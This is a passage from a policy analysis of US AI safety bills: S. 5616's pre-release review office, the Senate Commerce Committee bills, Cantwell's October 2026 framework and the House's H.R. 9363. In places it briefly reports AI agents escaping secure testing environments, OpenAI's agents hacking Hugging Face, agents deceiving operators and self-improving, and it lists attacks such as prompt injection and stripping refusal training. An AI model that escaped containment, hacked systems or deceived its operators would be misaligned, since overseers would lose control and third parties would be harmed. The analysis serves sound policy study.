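The president would nominate an Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, subject to Senate confirmation. The nominee would need experience and expertise in national security, but not in AI. The staff would together need technical knowledge of AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics. The list omits chemistry, which is odd for an office that would judge chemical weapons risks, though the under secretary could add other fields.

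The office could hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 employees outside the ordinary civil service rules. This would help it compete with AI companies for engineers, but the people judging whether a model was dangerous would have little protection from dismissal if their conclusions were unwelcome. The limit of 50 applies only to the exempt posts, so the office could have more staff. The bill does not require the office to fill any of these posts or to reserve them for technical staff, although the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the bill, described the provision as a team of 50 technical experts.

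Eight agencies would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. They are the departments of Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services; the Bureau of Industry and Security; NIST; the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the nuclear arsenal; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA); and the NSA. The president could add others. Borrowing employees is a practical way to get people who already have security clearances and know about weapons.

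The timetable is very tight. Commerce would have 180 days from enactment to set up the office. The testing standards, the evaluation, the customer-checking rules and the regulations would all be due one year from enactment, so an office that opened on its last permitted day would have about six months to produce them. Confirming an under secretary could take up much of that. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, criticized a later federal proposal because it "compresses what will be a multi-year build into single sentences." The criticism also applies to S. 5616, but the institute was most worried that Congress would displace state AI laws before the federal methods existed, and S. 5616 does not preempt any state law.

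### Standing duties for developers, chip sellers and cloud providers

Some of the bill's requirements would apply long before a model's release. The first is red-teaming, in which testers attack a model or try to provoke harmful behavior to find its weaknesses. The under secretary would write mandatory red-teaming standards in coordination with NIST, CISA and the Energy Department. The standards could cover all of a model's development, including how a developer selects its training data. For example, they might require a developer to remove certain virology papers before training begins. Each developer would have to follow the standards and report on how it had done so.

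Developers would also have to follow cybersecurity standards meant to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights. A thief could strip out the model's safeguards and run it without the developer's monitoring. CISA would oversee the standards and could adopt existing best practices instead of writing new ones. The bill sets no deadline for this part.

A third set of rules would apply to companies that sell advanced chips or rent out computing power. These know-your-customer rules would be similar to those banks already follow to detect money laundering. The companies would have to record each foreign customer's name and ultimate owner, its internet address where relevant, and where it would use the product. They would also have to look for and report customers or transactions that could threaten national security.

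These rules have a large gap. They treat any company organized under American law as a US person, so a foreign firm could avoid the rules for foreign customers by setting up a Delaware subsidiary and renting computing power through it. But the rules are broader in one respect than the April framework, which concerned only large amounts of computing hardware. The bill sets no minimum size for a cloud customer, so a small foreign business renting server space for its website would count unless the under secretary wrote an exception.

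Finally, owners of the largest data centers would report each center's location and owner to the office. The threshold is a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, a center of that size would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11 and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. At a third of full capacity, it would take about five weeks. The requirement would therefore cover sites that could train a covered model in weeks. It would not cover a developer that spread the training over several smaller sites or used one smaller site for many months.

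### The evaluation

Before releasing a covered model, a developer would have to test it with an evaluation designed by the office and send the office the results. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors' announcement from Senator Maggie Hassan, calls this a "take-home test." The phrase is accurate, since the office would assess the results but the developer would run the test unsupervised. At CAISI, government staff usually run the tests.

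The evaluation would measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. The under secretary would first establish, as a baseline, how far someone could get toward such a weapon or cyberattack without using a covered model. For example, if a graduate student could complete three of the ten steps in making a nerve agent with a search engine, and seven with the model's help, the model would have added four. The bill does not specify whose ability to measure, and the choice would affect the results considerably, because a model that helps a beginner a lot might teach an experienced chemist nothing.

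The baseline also excludes every covered model already on the market, so a developer couldn't defend its new model by showing that a competitor's product gave the same dangerous help. The exclusion seems sensible if the competitor's model was never reviewed because it was released before the law took effect. It is less useful if anyone can already download that model, since blocking the new one would then protect very little.

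The office would grade the results on whether the developer had built in sufficient safeguards, using standard rubrics that it would also have to submit to Congress. The bill sets no numerical standard for "sufficient," so in practice the under secretary would decide how much risk was acceptable.

A company that tests its own product has an obvious incentive to test leniently. MIRI had asked for mandatory external audits of both safety and security because it thought laboratories should not assess their own work. The bill partly meets this request. The office evaluates the test results, can demand any additional materials it considers necessary, and may verify that developers follow the cybersecurity standards. But the bill does not clearly let the office run its own tests on the model. "Materials" could mean the model itself or only documents about it, and a company might argue in court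 for the narrower reading.

MIRI also said that nobody had a reliable way to tell whether a tester had drawn out everything a model could do, a scientific problem that an outside auditor would face too. When a model fails to explain a dangerous procedure, it may be unable to, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. A test that found no dangerous capability would therefore be weaker evidence than a test that found one.

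### The 90-day review

The developer would send the office its test results and a written notice that it wanted to release the model. The under secretary could then choose whether to start a review. Any review would have to end within 90 days of the office accepting the notice, three times the longest period of early access in President Trump's 2026 order. During the review, the under secretary would grade the evaluation, decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, and check that the developer had complied with the rest of the law. Other agencies could take part. After the review, the office would have five days to tell the developer the outcome.

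The under secretary could prohibit a release only after finding that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" national security risks of the five permitted kinds. A developer could be fined for failing to file a report, but that failure alone would not justify a ban. The under secretary would have to explain any ban to the company.

The company could respond by sending new material, such as evidence of better safeguards, and asking for a second review, which the office would have to complete within another 90 days. It could also appeal to the secretary of commerce, who would have 90 days to confirm or change the decision. If the company did both in turn, the official stages could last 280 days (95 for the first review and notice, 95 for the second, and 90 for the appeal), by which time most developers would have a newer model.

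In their announcement, the sponsors compared the process to a CFIUS review. MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce* attributes the comparison to the bill, which does not contain it. In both processes, a company notifies the government of a plan, and several agencies examine it for national security risks. CFIUS often approves investments with conditions, but S. 5616 mentions only a ban. The bill also omits the April framework's tiers, which would have let a risky model go to vetted customers. An under secretary might get a similar result by negotiation if a company offered to limit access to avoid a ban.

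The loss of the tiers matters most for open-weight models. MIRI explained in its comments that anyone who has a model's weights can quickly and cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, so a regulator should treat an open-weight model as if it had no such training. The bill counts open-source release as deployment, so the office would review these models too. If the under secretary accepted MIRI's reasoning, an open-weight model with dangerous knowledge would probably fail the review however well its developer had trained it to refuse. The bill provides no license that would let the developer offer the same model to a few customers while keeping the weights private.

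The announcement also promised a "presumption of approval." FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* repeated the phrase, but it does not appear in the bill. The procedure has roughly that effect, because a company would not need permission to release its model. If the office did nothing or missed its deadline, there would be no ban. This is the largest change from April, when the senators wanted a license for every frontier model.

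The bill also leaves a serious gap because it does not expressly require a company to wait for the review to finish. It forbids the release of a model that the under secretary has already prohibited, but a developer could file its results, release the model the next day, and argue that it had broken no rule. The senators clearly expected companies to wait, because they called the procedure a pre-deployment review. The secretary of commerce could probably fix the problem by regulation, since the bill allows rules on the timing of developers' duties. But the central safeguard would then depend on a rule that the secretary does not have to issue and that a company could challenge.

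The office also could not recall a model. It could prohibit a release through a review, which must end within 90 days of the accepted notice. If someone discovered six months later that a model could design a pathogen, the bill would give the under secretary no authority to order the company to withdraw the model.

### Penalties and money

Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years. For any other breach, the under secretary would have to impose a fine of up to $1 million a day, whether or not the company knew it was breaking the law. The maximum would be the same for a developer that skipped its evaluation and a data center owner who failed to report an address, but the under secretary could set a much lower amount. The attorney general could also go to federal court to enforce the act.

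A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year. That would ruin a small company, but a very large one might decide to pay it if releasing a model early was worth more. Prison is harder to treat as a business expense, which is probably why the senators made it a penalty for defying a ban.

The bill authorizes $50 million for the office, five times CAISI's current yearly budget, but doesn't specify whether the sum is for one year or several. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. If it had to last five years, the office would have the same yearly budget as CAISI has now but far more work, including writing several sets of rules, reviewing models against a deadline and defending its decisions in court. The bill would allow an understaffed office to let most notices pass without a review.

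### What NIST and the AI Safety Institute would keep

The bill gives NIST a supporting part in most of the work and the final decision in none of it.

| Task | Who is in charge | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming standards | Under secretary | Coordinates on the standards |
| Cybersecurity standards | Head of CISA | Coordinates on the standards |
| Design of the evaluation | Under secretary | Coordinates, with seven other agencies |
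| Review and decision on release | Under secretary | Takes part if the under secretary wants it to |
| Staff | Under secretary | Lends at least one employee for a year or more |
| Best practices and technical help | Director of NIST | May provide them through AISI |

AISI has a role only in the last row. NIST's director, acting through the institute, "may" offer developers and the new office advice on reducing the five risks, along with technical help. This help would be optional, but the director would have to report to Congress on the subject within a year. The senators' announcement said the bill would direct the office to collaborate with AISI, but the bill contains no such instruction.

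The bill does not establish the institute in law either. A commerce secretary could have closed AISI after the bill passed, and the review office would have continued without it. If both had survived, a developer might have dealt with two Commerce offices over the same model, voluntarily sharing it with AISI's testers and then sending the under secretary the results of a different, mandatory evaluation. The bill does not specify how one office would use the other's findings.

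There is a reasonable case for separating testing from enforcement. Companies may show more to testers who cannot punish them, and AISI could have kept that advantage while the new office enforced the rules. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, a later proposal from a center-left research group, would instead combine the two jobs by having CAISI decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Supporters, critics and the end of the bill

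Two advocacy groups welcomed the bill immediately. In the Center for AI Policy's statement *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, said the bill would provide a great deal of security "at little or no cost to innovation," but he did not estimate the security gained or the cost. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a bipartisan "launchpad" for the next Congress, according to MacKenzie's article *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. The article presents the bill as a guard against the "misalignment" of AI as well as its misuse. This overstates the bill's scope, since the evaluations could cover a model's aims only where they were relevant to the five risks.

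*Certified Safe*, an August 2024 report that cites the senators' letter, similarly proposes that developers get approval both before they develop a frontier model and before they release it. It argues that such checks suit the way companies already build these models. S. 5616 requires less at both stages. The senators had dropped even the duty to notify the government before training, and they had replaced the license with a review that might never happen.

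MIRI's comments, sent in May 2024, were friendly but called for the framework to go further. The main objections from the other side came later and were aimed at government vetting in general. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from AEI, a conservative research institute, argues that the government cannot certify a model as safe when its own developer cannot predict its failures. The office proposed in S. 5616 would have a narrower task, judging safeguards against five specific risks, but it would still be difficult to draw out a model's full abilities. AEI also argues that the cost of compliance favors established companies. A company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can probably afford the evaluation, so AEI's point applies better to small firms that fine-tune other companies' models.

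Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raised a different problem in remarks that appear on the website of Encode, an advocacy group. She said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally, and that barriers to release do nothing to reduce those risks and lengthen the time in which only the company has the model. Under S. 5616, a company deploys a model only when it gives access to someone outside the company. It could therefore use a prohibited model in its own research indefinitely, subject to the red-teaming and cybersecurity standards. Those standards partly address Toner's objection because they apply during development, but they cover only the same five risks.

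A company might also argue that a ban on releasing its model is a prior restraint, an official block on speech before anyone has heard it, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. Courts have not settled whether a model or its output counts as speech. If it does, they would look for the protections they have required in other licensing schemes, such as clear standards, quick decisions, prompt access to a judge and a burden of proof on the government. The bill sets deadlines and requires the under secretary to make a finding before banning anything. But the bill's standard of "insufficiently mitigated" risk is vague, and it allows appeals only to the under secretary's superior. A company could probably still sue under general administrative law, but that might take years.

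The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, argued in July 2026 that even a vetting system set up by Congress should publish its reasons and allow criticism and appeal. Under S. 5616, the office would give its reasons only to the company concerned. Congress would get yearly figures on the number of reviews and their outcomes, so the public might learn that the office had banned a model but not why.

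The Senate never debated the bill. The sponsors introduced it on December 19, 2024, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which held no vote on it. AIP's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), the American Institute of Physics' record of the bill, lists no action after its introduction. The bill lapsed when the Congress ended 15 days after it was introduced. Romney, who had not run for reelection, left the Senate the same day. Green-Lowe had acknowledged in his statement that the bill came too late to pass, and Romney had presented it as a starting point for discussion with the incoming Trump administration.

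## The Senate Commerce Committee's bills, from voluntary to binding standards

On December 18, 2024, the day before Romney and his colleagues introduced S. 5616, the Senate Commerce Committee sent two milder AI bills to the full Senate. Maria Cantwell (D-Washington) then chaired the committee, which oversees NIST. Her bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would have written the AI Safety Institute into law without giving it any power over companies. The other, from John Thune (R-South Dakota) and Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota), would have required some companies to report to the Commerce Department. Both bills lapsed about two weeks later. Cantwell helped reintroduce hers in February 2026, but by October she was calling for binding federal standards and an independent audit of the most capable models before release.

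### The cuts of 2024

Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the first version, S. 4178, on April 18, 2024, with seven other senators. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), printed in December, contains both their text and the text that replaced it in committee. The April text listed 20 functions for the institute. The institute would have researched how to measure the safety, reliability and privacy of AI models, regularly evaluated their capabilities, and written guidelines to help agencies track incidents in which AI caused harm. Under a related program, developers could have volunteered their models for tests of accuracy and bias, and the government could have published the findings.

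The committee approved the bill on July 31 but replaced its whole text, according to LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024). FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed* reports that the committee approved it by voice vote, as part of a package of bills. A voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted.

The new text kept the institute's name but reduced its functions to seven. It dropped the research on measuring safety, the regular capability evaluations, the incident guidelines and the bias tests. The institute could still assess AI systems, using public information or information that companies volunteered. The committee also changed the purpose of the institute's guidance from promoting "safe" development and use of AI, as in the April version, to promoting "reliable and secure" development and use.

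The committee made these cuts while Democrats controlled it, ten months before Lutnick took "safety" out of the institute's name. Cantwell probably accepted them to keep Republican support. The sponsors hoped to attach the bill to that year's defense policy act, but a few Republican senators, including Ted Cruz of Texas, still objected, and the act passed without it, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*.

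### What the center would do under the 2026 bill

Young, Cantwell, John Hickenlooper (D-Colorado) and Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) introduced the new version, S. 3952, on February 26, 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give NIST's director 90 days from enactment to establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST already has one, so the bill would mainly give it a legal foundation. It would also write that name into law, although the administration has changed it again.

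The guidance was first for "safe" AI, then for "reliable and secure" AI, and is now only for "secure" AI. The word "safety" still appears in a few minor provisions. For example, the United States could form alliances on AI standards only with countries that have sufficient "safety standards," although the bill would not set any binding safety standards for the United States.

But the list of functions grew from seven to 17. Much of the testing work would be developing methods for others to use. The center would catalog the metrics and methods that companies and universities use to test AI systems, and check whether they work. (Axios calls these benchmarks, a word the committee removed from this part of the bill in 2024.) It would support red-teaming and set up a blue-teaming service, in which specialists look for weaknesses in an organization's AI system and help fix them. It would also write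 voluntary guidelines on detecting and labeling AI-generated content, a task Lutnick's 2025 statement had left out.

Some of the new functions deal with dangers similar to those S. 5616 addressed. The center would examine safeguards against cyberattacks on AI systems and against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other functions have little to do with testing, such as listing occupations in which the country needs more people with AI training, studying weaknesses in the chip supply, and looking for ways the government could use AI against fraud. The bill sets no priorities among the 17 functions and no minimum number of evaluations, so a secretary who disliked model testing could do very little of it and still comply.

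NIST's director would also support voluntary consensus standards for testing AI, which companies, researchers and officials negotiate in private standards organizations. The standards could cover training data, cloud infrastructure, trained models, and tests in which people work alongside the system. They would describe how to test a system, but not what result is good enough. The bill expressly gives NIST's director no new enforcement authority.

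A company that shared information with the center would decide what was confidential. Only the company and the center would have access to that material, which would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. NIST could release information in an aggregated form that did not identify its source. These protections might persuade a nervous developer to cooperate, but they could also make it harder to publish a report on a named American model without the company's agreement, as AISI did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The bill does not require the center to publish its evaluations, so officials could still pause them, as they did in June 2026.

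The bill also has no rules on who leads the center. Under the April 2024 text, a director would be appointed by and report directly to the head of NIST. The 2026 text mentions a director only in passing, in a section about the Energy Department's money. The bill would make the center harder to abolish, but the administration could replace its director as easily as it can now.

### The consortium and the shared testbeds

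NIST would have to set up a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups within 180 days of enactment. NIST would have to consult the members at least quarterly and report to Congress each year on what they had contributed. AISI formed a similar consortium without a statute, so this part of the bill would again mainly protect an existing arrangement.

NIST and the Energy Department would start a joint testbed program within a year, in coordination with the National Science Foundation. A testbed is a physical or virtual facility for rigorous, repeatable tests. The Energy Department's national laboratories could supply advanced computers and classified facilities, and NIST could supply measurement methods.

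The program would prioritize security problems, including whether AI systems can carry out cyberattacks on their own or help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. Officials would also have to consider models trained mainly on biological sequences, which could help someone design a pathogen. Where practicable, the program would include both tests that need a lot of computing power and tests that need little, which smaller organizations might be able to run. Developers of general-purpose models, AI agents and robots could volunteer their products for testing. The program would end seven years after enactment.

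The bill's confidentiality rule seems to conflict with this plan. In the testbed program, only the company and NIST could access material the company considered confidential, but an Energy Department laboratory testing an unreleased model would need access too. A company could avoid the problem by not claiming confidentiality, but it would have good commercial reasons to claim it. The sponsors may have assumed that companies would consent case by case, though the bill has no procedure for that.

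NIST would have to reimburse the Energy Department for computing time, expertise and other help. "The Secretary" could waive this requirement to serve the Commerce Department's missions, but the bill does not specify which secretary. If it is the commerce secretary, the Commerce Department could exempt NIST, its own agency, from paying the Energy Department.

### Staff, foreign organizations and money

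NIST may appoint up to 15 critical technical experts and set their basic pay. The bill would raise the limit to 30 and extend this authority through 2035. The posts are for NIST as a whole, so the center might get only some of them. S. 5616 proposed up to 50 exempt posts for its smaller organization alone.

The sponsors were more cautious about temporary fellows, a category that includes contractors and consultants. Before a fellow did any AI work under the bill, the fellow and the agency head would have to certify that the fellow would not perform "inherently governmental" functions, which only public officials should perform. An inspector general would check every year what fellows were doing and who was paying them. This makes sense for an office that tests commercial products, because someone with an interest in the results might be paying a fellow's salary.

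The bill would bar any organization owned, controlled or influenced by the government of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from using the center's resources. The definition of influence depends partly on whether the government could use its power over the organization to expose classified information or disrupt a classified contract. Read literally, the definition might not cover a Chinese AI company that has never done classified work for the United States, although NIST's director would write more detailed criteria. The ban would not stop the center from testing Chinese models itself.

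China would also be ineligible for the new standards alliances until the US trade representative found that it had kept the promises it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. Under the 2026 version, the alliances would also aim to counter foreign adversaries' influence on AI governance. That brings the bill closer to the mission Lutnick gave CAISI.

The bill authorizes no specific sum for the center, the consortium or the testbeds. The center would have to carry out its longer list of functions, and help pay for the national laboratories' time, with whatever Congress appropriated. On its current $10 million a year, it would probably have to neglect some of those functions.

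Much of the rest of the bill promotes AI. The White House would identify 20 datasets for agencies to create or improve, and Congress's auditors would look for federal laws that hold AI back, including energy and infrastructure laws. The government could also offer prizes for solving technical problems. The National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, would help choose the subjects, but FedScoop noted when the bill appeared that the panel had not met in public since Trump took office. The bill's mixture of aims may explain why both the Software & Information Industry Association and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed Romney's much stricter bill, supported this one.

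S. 3952 has made little progress. In April, BillTrack50 (2026) listed the bill's last action as an order for a star print, a corrected reprint of the text. In July, PolicySoup's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) still listed it as in committee. Cruz, who had objected to the 2024 version, was by then the committee's chair.

### Thune and Klobuchar's accountability bill

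Thune and Klobuchar had introduced S. 3312, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, on November 15, 2023, two weeks after Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute. The bill would have given NIST some similar work, including developing standards for detecting AI-generated content and recording where content came from. NIST would also have recommended safeguards for agencies that used high-risk AI.

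S. 3312 went further than Cantwell's bill, S. 4178, by putting duties on companies. According to Akin Gump's *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation and Accountability Act* (2023), companies that deployed "critical-impact" AI would have to assess its risks and submit transparency reports to the Commerce Department. These reports would give Commerce information that companies could withhold under S. 4178, though requiring a report is much less intrusive than testing the model.

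Thune and Klobuchar's bill also classified AI systems by their impact, whereas S. 5616 covered models above a certain amount of computing power. It distinguished the companies that develop a system from those that deploy it. A fairly simple program that helped run a power grid might therefore be subject to stricter requirements than a much more capable chatbot. This approach works well for accidents and bad decisions in sensitive settings, but is weaker against a general-purpose model that becomes dangerous when someone uses it for an unexpected purpose.

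The Commerce Committee approved S. 3312 in July 2024. The Office of Sen. John Thune (2024) presented it as basic rules that would protect consumers and "limit government intervention." By December the bill had four sponsors from each party (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act*, 2024), but it did not become law.

Thune became Senate majority leader in January 2025, which gave a revival of his bill a better chance of reaching the floor. He, Klobuchar and Cruz were revising it in September 2026. WLRN cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating the harms of their models. This could mean that an agency would enforce a duty to take precautions or that victims could sue, and Commerce's role would be very different in each case. If the report is accurate, the revision would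 also put more responsibility on the companies that make models. The 2023 bill's reporting duty fell on companies that deployed critical-impact systems.

Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that Cruz favors a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and thinks a federal standard must deal with the growing patchwork of state laws. Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations over Thune's bill.

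### Cantwell's framework of October 2026

Cantwell published her own plan on October 7. Its six principles include protection for children, support for workers and international cooperation, but the most detailed part concerns frontier models. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable, risk-based standards for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The standards would address cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, AI that improves itself, and agents that escape from secure testing environments. Such escapes were a concern because OpenAI's agents had hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, that summer.

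Developers could not release a covered model until an independent auditor confirmed that it met the standards. Government and outside experts would also test models continually. A Democratic committee aide told Roll Call that national security experts might test whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon, while a private organization might be better at testing whether an agent deceives its operators. Developers would have to disclose their models' potential risks to the public and report safety incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

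Cantwell had cosponsored S. 3952 only seven months earlier. The two plans have little in common beyond NIST.

| Subject | S. 3952, February 2026 | Cantwell's framework, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Full bill | Principles, with no legislative text |
| Standards | Voluntary, mainly on how to test AI | Binding, on how safe a model must be |
| Access for testers | If the developer agrees | Continual testing by government and outside experts |
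| Before release | No requirement | Independent audit must confirm compliance |
| Incidents | Advice on responding to cyber incidents | Developers must report them |
| Loss of human control | Not among the center's functions | Among the risks that standards must address |
| Enforcement | No new authority | Undecided |

Cantwell's framework would require NIST to judge AI risks as well as measure them. In CAISI's 2025 jailbreaking test, even the American reference models complied with 8 percent of malicious requests. Under S. 3952, the center could publish a method for measuring such rates and leave others to judge them, whereas Cantwell's framework would make NIST decide whether 8 percent was low enough to release a model. Measurement alone cannot settle that question, because the answer also depends on how NIST weighs a product's benefits against the chance of a disaster.

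NIST would also need reliable tests for every risk on the list. It has more experience testing for cyber and chemical risks than for loss of control, and a measurable standard would be hard to write without a good way to measure the danger. NIST could begin with the risks it knows how to test, but this would leave a gap where Cantwell is most worried. It could also let private auditors use their judgment for the other risks, which would give them a great deal of discretion.

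Cantwell's framework is stricter than Romney's bill, S. 5616, in one important way. It would keep a model off the market until the model passed an audit, whereas S. 5616 would have let a developer release a model unless the under secretary banned it. Under Cantwell's framework, a shortage of auditors would therefore delay even companies with safe models.

Open-source models would get their own standards, intended to reduce catastrophic misuse and give developers clear guidance. The audit before release matters most for these models because the developer could not recall downloaded copies if later tests found a serious danger. But even a good audit at release would not stop an agent from escaping during training or testing, so Cantwell would have to rely on the development standards and continual testing to address that risk.

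### Who would enforce the standards

Cantwell calls her standards enforceable, but NIST has never enforced standards on companies, and S. 3952 would not have changed that. The committee aide told Roll Call that senators would work out the enforcement mechanism as they turned the framework into a bill. It could include civil or criminal penalties, depending on the violation.

Besides penalties, binding standards would need an official with the authority to investigate developers, stop releases and sue companies. Congress could give that authority to the secretary of commerce, acting through a new office as in Romney's bill, to the Federal Trade Commission, which already polices deceptive business practices, or to the Justice Department. NIST could then write the standards without enforcing them, as it does in federal computer security, where agencies must follow some of its standards but NIST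 does not punish those that fail to. Even if NIST had no enforcement role, companies might become warier of lending it unreleased models once it wrote their rules.

A bill would also have to settle who approves the auditors and who pays them. If developers could choose and pay their own, auditors would have a reason to be lenient. Someone would have to hear developers' appeals, since failing an audit would keep a valuable product off the market. Congress would also need to define which models are covered and decide whether each update to a released model requires a new audit. AI companies change their products often, so a strict rule could create a constant queue for audits, while a loose one could let a developer add dangerous abilities after the audit.

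The aide expected the framework to become one or more bipartisan bills. In October, Roll Call noted that Cantwell might return as the committee's chair if Democrats won the Senate, as they did in November. As chair, she could schedule a markup without Cruz's agreement, but she would still need Republican votes on the Senate floor. Cruz's interest in independent judges suggests that outside audits may be easier to agree on than a federal power to enforce the results.

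## The House's AI Security and Innovation Act and the dispute over money

S. 3952 would give NIST's center 17 functions but does not specify a budget. Representative Jay Obernolte's House bills do specify one. The current bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorize $20 million a year, though Obernolte has said the center needs about $100 million.

Obernolte's first attempt was H.R. 9497, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), which he introduced on September 9, 2024, with another Republican, Frank Lucas, and two Democrats, Ted Lieu and Zoe Lofgren. It proposed a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability at NIST, run by NIST's director or a designee. The center could have tested AI systems and done research to support voluntary standards, but it could not have required companies to share anything. The bill authorized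 $10 million for fiscal 2025 and no sum for the later years of the center's six-year life. It would also have extended NIST's special authority to hire technical experts from 2027 to 2029, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google endorsed the bill, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The committee approved it two days after its introduction, but it went no further and lapsed in January 2025.

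### What H.R. 9363 would have the center do

Obernolte introduced H.R. 9363 on June 18, 2026. His first cosponsors were Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and three Republicans, including Brian Babin of Texas, who chairs the House Science Committee. A week later the committee replaced the text with its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would keep the center at NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The revised text does not use the word "safety," which appeared throughout H.R. 9497.

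The center's basic job would be to measure the risks that AI systems pose to national and economic security. Its director would evaluate advanced systems from the United States and "foreign adversaries" (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), compare US and adversary capabilities, and look for security flaws and hostile foreign activity. The director would also help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards, then check whether companies were adopting them and what was stopping those that weren't.

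Much of the security work would concern attacks on AI systems. The bill lists seven kinds, including hiding malicious code in a saved model file, copying a model by questioning it repeatedly, and planting instructions in material that an AI system will read. CAISI tested DeepSeek's agents against the last kind of attack in 2025.

The director "shall" perform these duties under H.R. 9363, so they are firmer than those in H.R. 9497, which listed things the center "may" do. But H.R. 9363 sets no minimum number of evaluations and no deadline for them, so a director could comply by running a few tests a year.

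The director would have 180 days from enactment to define which systems are advanced enough to be "covered," in coordination with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and CISA. The bill bases the definition on a system's characteristics and capabilities, without mentioning computing power, and would let the director update it at any time. This avoids the main weakness of the fixed threshold in S. 5616, which only Congress could have changed. Leaving the definition to officials is also easier here because developers of covered systems would have no new obligations.

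### What stays voluntary

Developers would still choose whether to sign agreements with the center. The center could then run classified or unclassified tests for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The bill gives the director no power to write regulations or enforce anything, and sets no penalty for refusing a test.

The bill would give companies two legal protections that make cooperation less risky for them. First, the center would need a company's consent to publish information the company had provided, and that information would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Second, no federal, state, local or tribal government could use the information to regulate the company's related activities.

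The second protection could make state enforcement harder. If a developer gave the center internal records showing that its model can help design a pathogen, the center could warn the White House, but a state regulator could not act on the records and would need to find the evidence some other way. It is less clear whether the center's own test results would count as information the company had provided, though a company would have a strong interest in arguing that they did.

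The bill would allow but not require the director to publish evaluations, so it would not have prevented the pause in CAISI's public reports in June. Publications would go through NIST's usual internal review when the director considered that practical.

The committee made substantive changes to the bill, although its record describes the revised text as making "conforming and technical changes." The version Obernolte introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have required the director to publish the center's standards and to consult AI developers before doing so. The committee removed both requirements. It also barred companies located in the four adversary countries from signing testing agreements, although the center could still test their models without one.

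### The director and the expiry date

The secretary of commerce, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director within three months of enactment. The director would need relevant experience but not Senate confirmation, and would have no fixed term. The sponsors added no protection against dismissal, although CAISI had changed leadership twice in four months.

Under the bill, the director would take part in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convened, and could send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. The secretary would be allowed, but not required, to study whether to move the center out of NIST, either into another Commerce agency or as an agency of its own.

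PRIA's *AI Security and Innovation Act*, a bill-tracking summary, notes that the center's section would expire five years after enactment, although the bill authorizes money for six fiscal years, 2027 through 2032. These provisions, which appear one after the other in the bill, can fit together. If the bill were enacted in fiscal 2027, which runs from October 1, 2026, to September 30, 2027, the section would expire in fiscal 2032. For example, if the president signed the bill on December 15, 2026, the section would expire on December 15, 2031, two and a half months into fiscal 2032. Congress would have authorized money for that full fiscal year even though the center might not last until the end of it.

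After that date, the center could continue at the secretary's discretion, as CAISI does now. But the confidentiality rules would expire with the rest of the section, which might worry a company that had handed over sensitive material in the fourth year. Other laws protecting trade secrets would still apply.

Some of the drafting is careless. The bill's entry for the table of contents still calls the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The staffing provision has a more serious flaw. It lets the secretary hire whatever employees the center needs, as well as technical experts outside the ordinary civil service rules, but then allows no more than 15 people "under this subsection." Read literally, that would limit the whole staff to 15. The sponsors evidently meant the limit to cover only the exempt experts, since Obernolte described it that way in committee.

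### The committee vote and what has happened since

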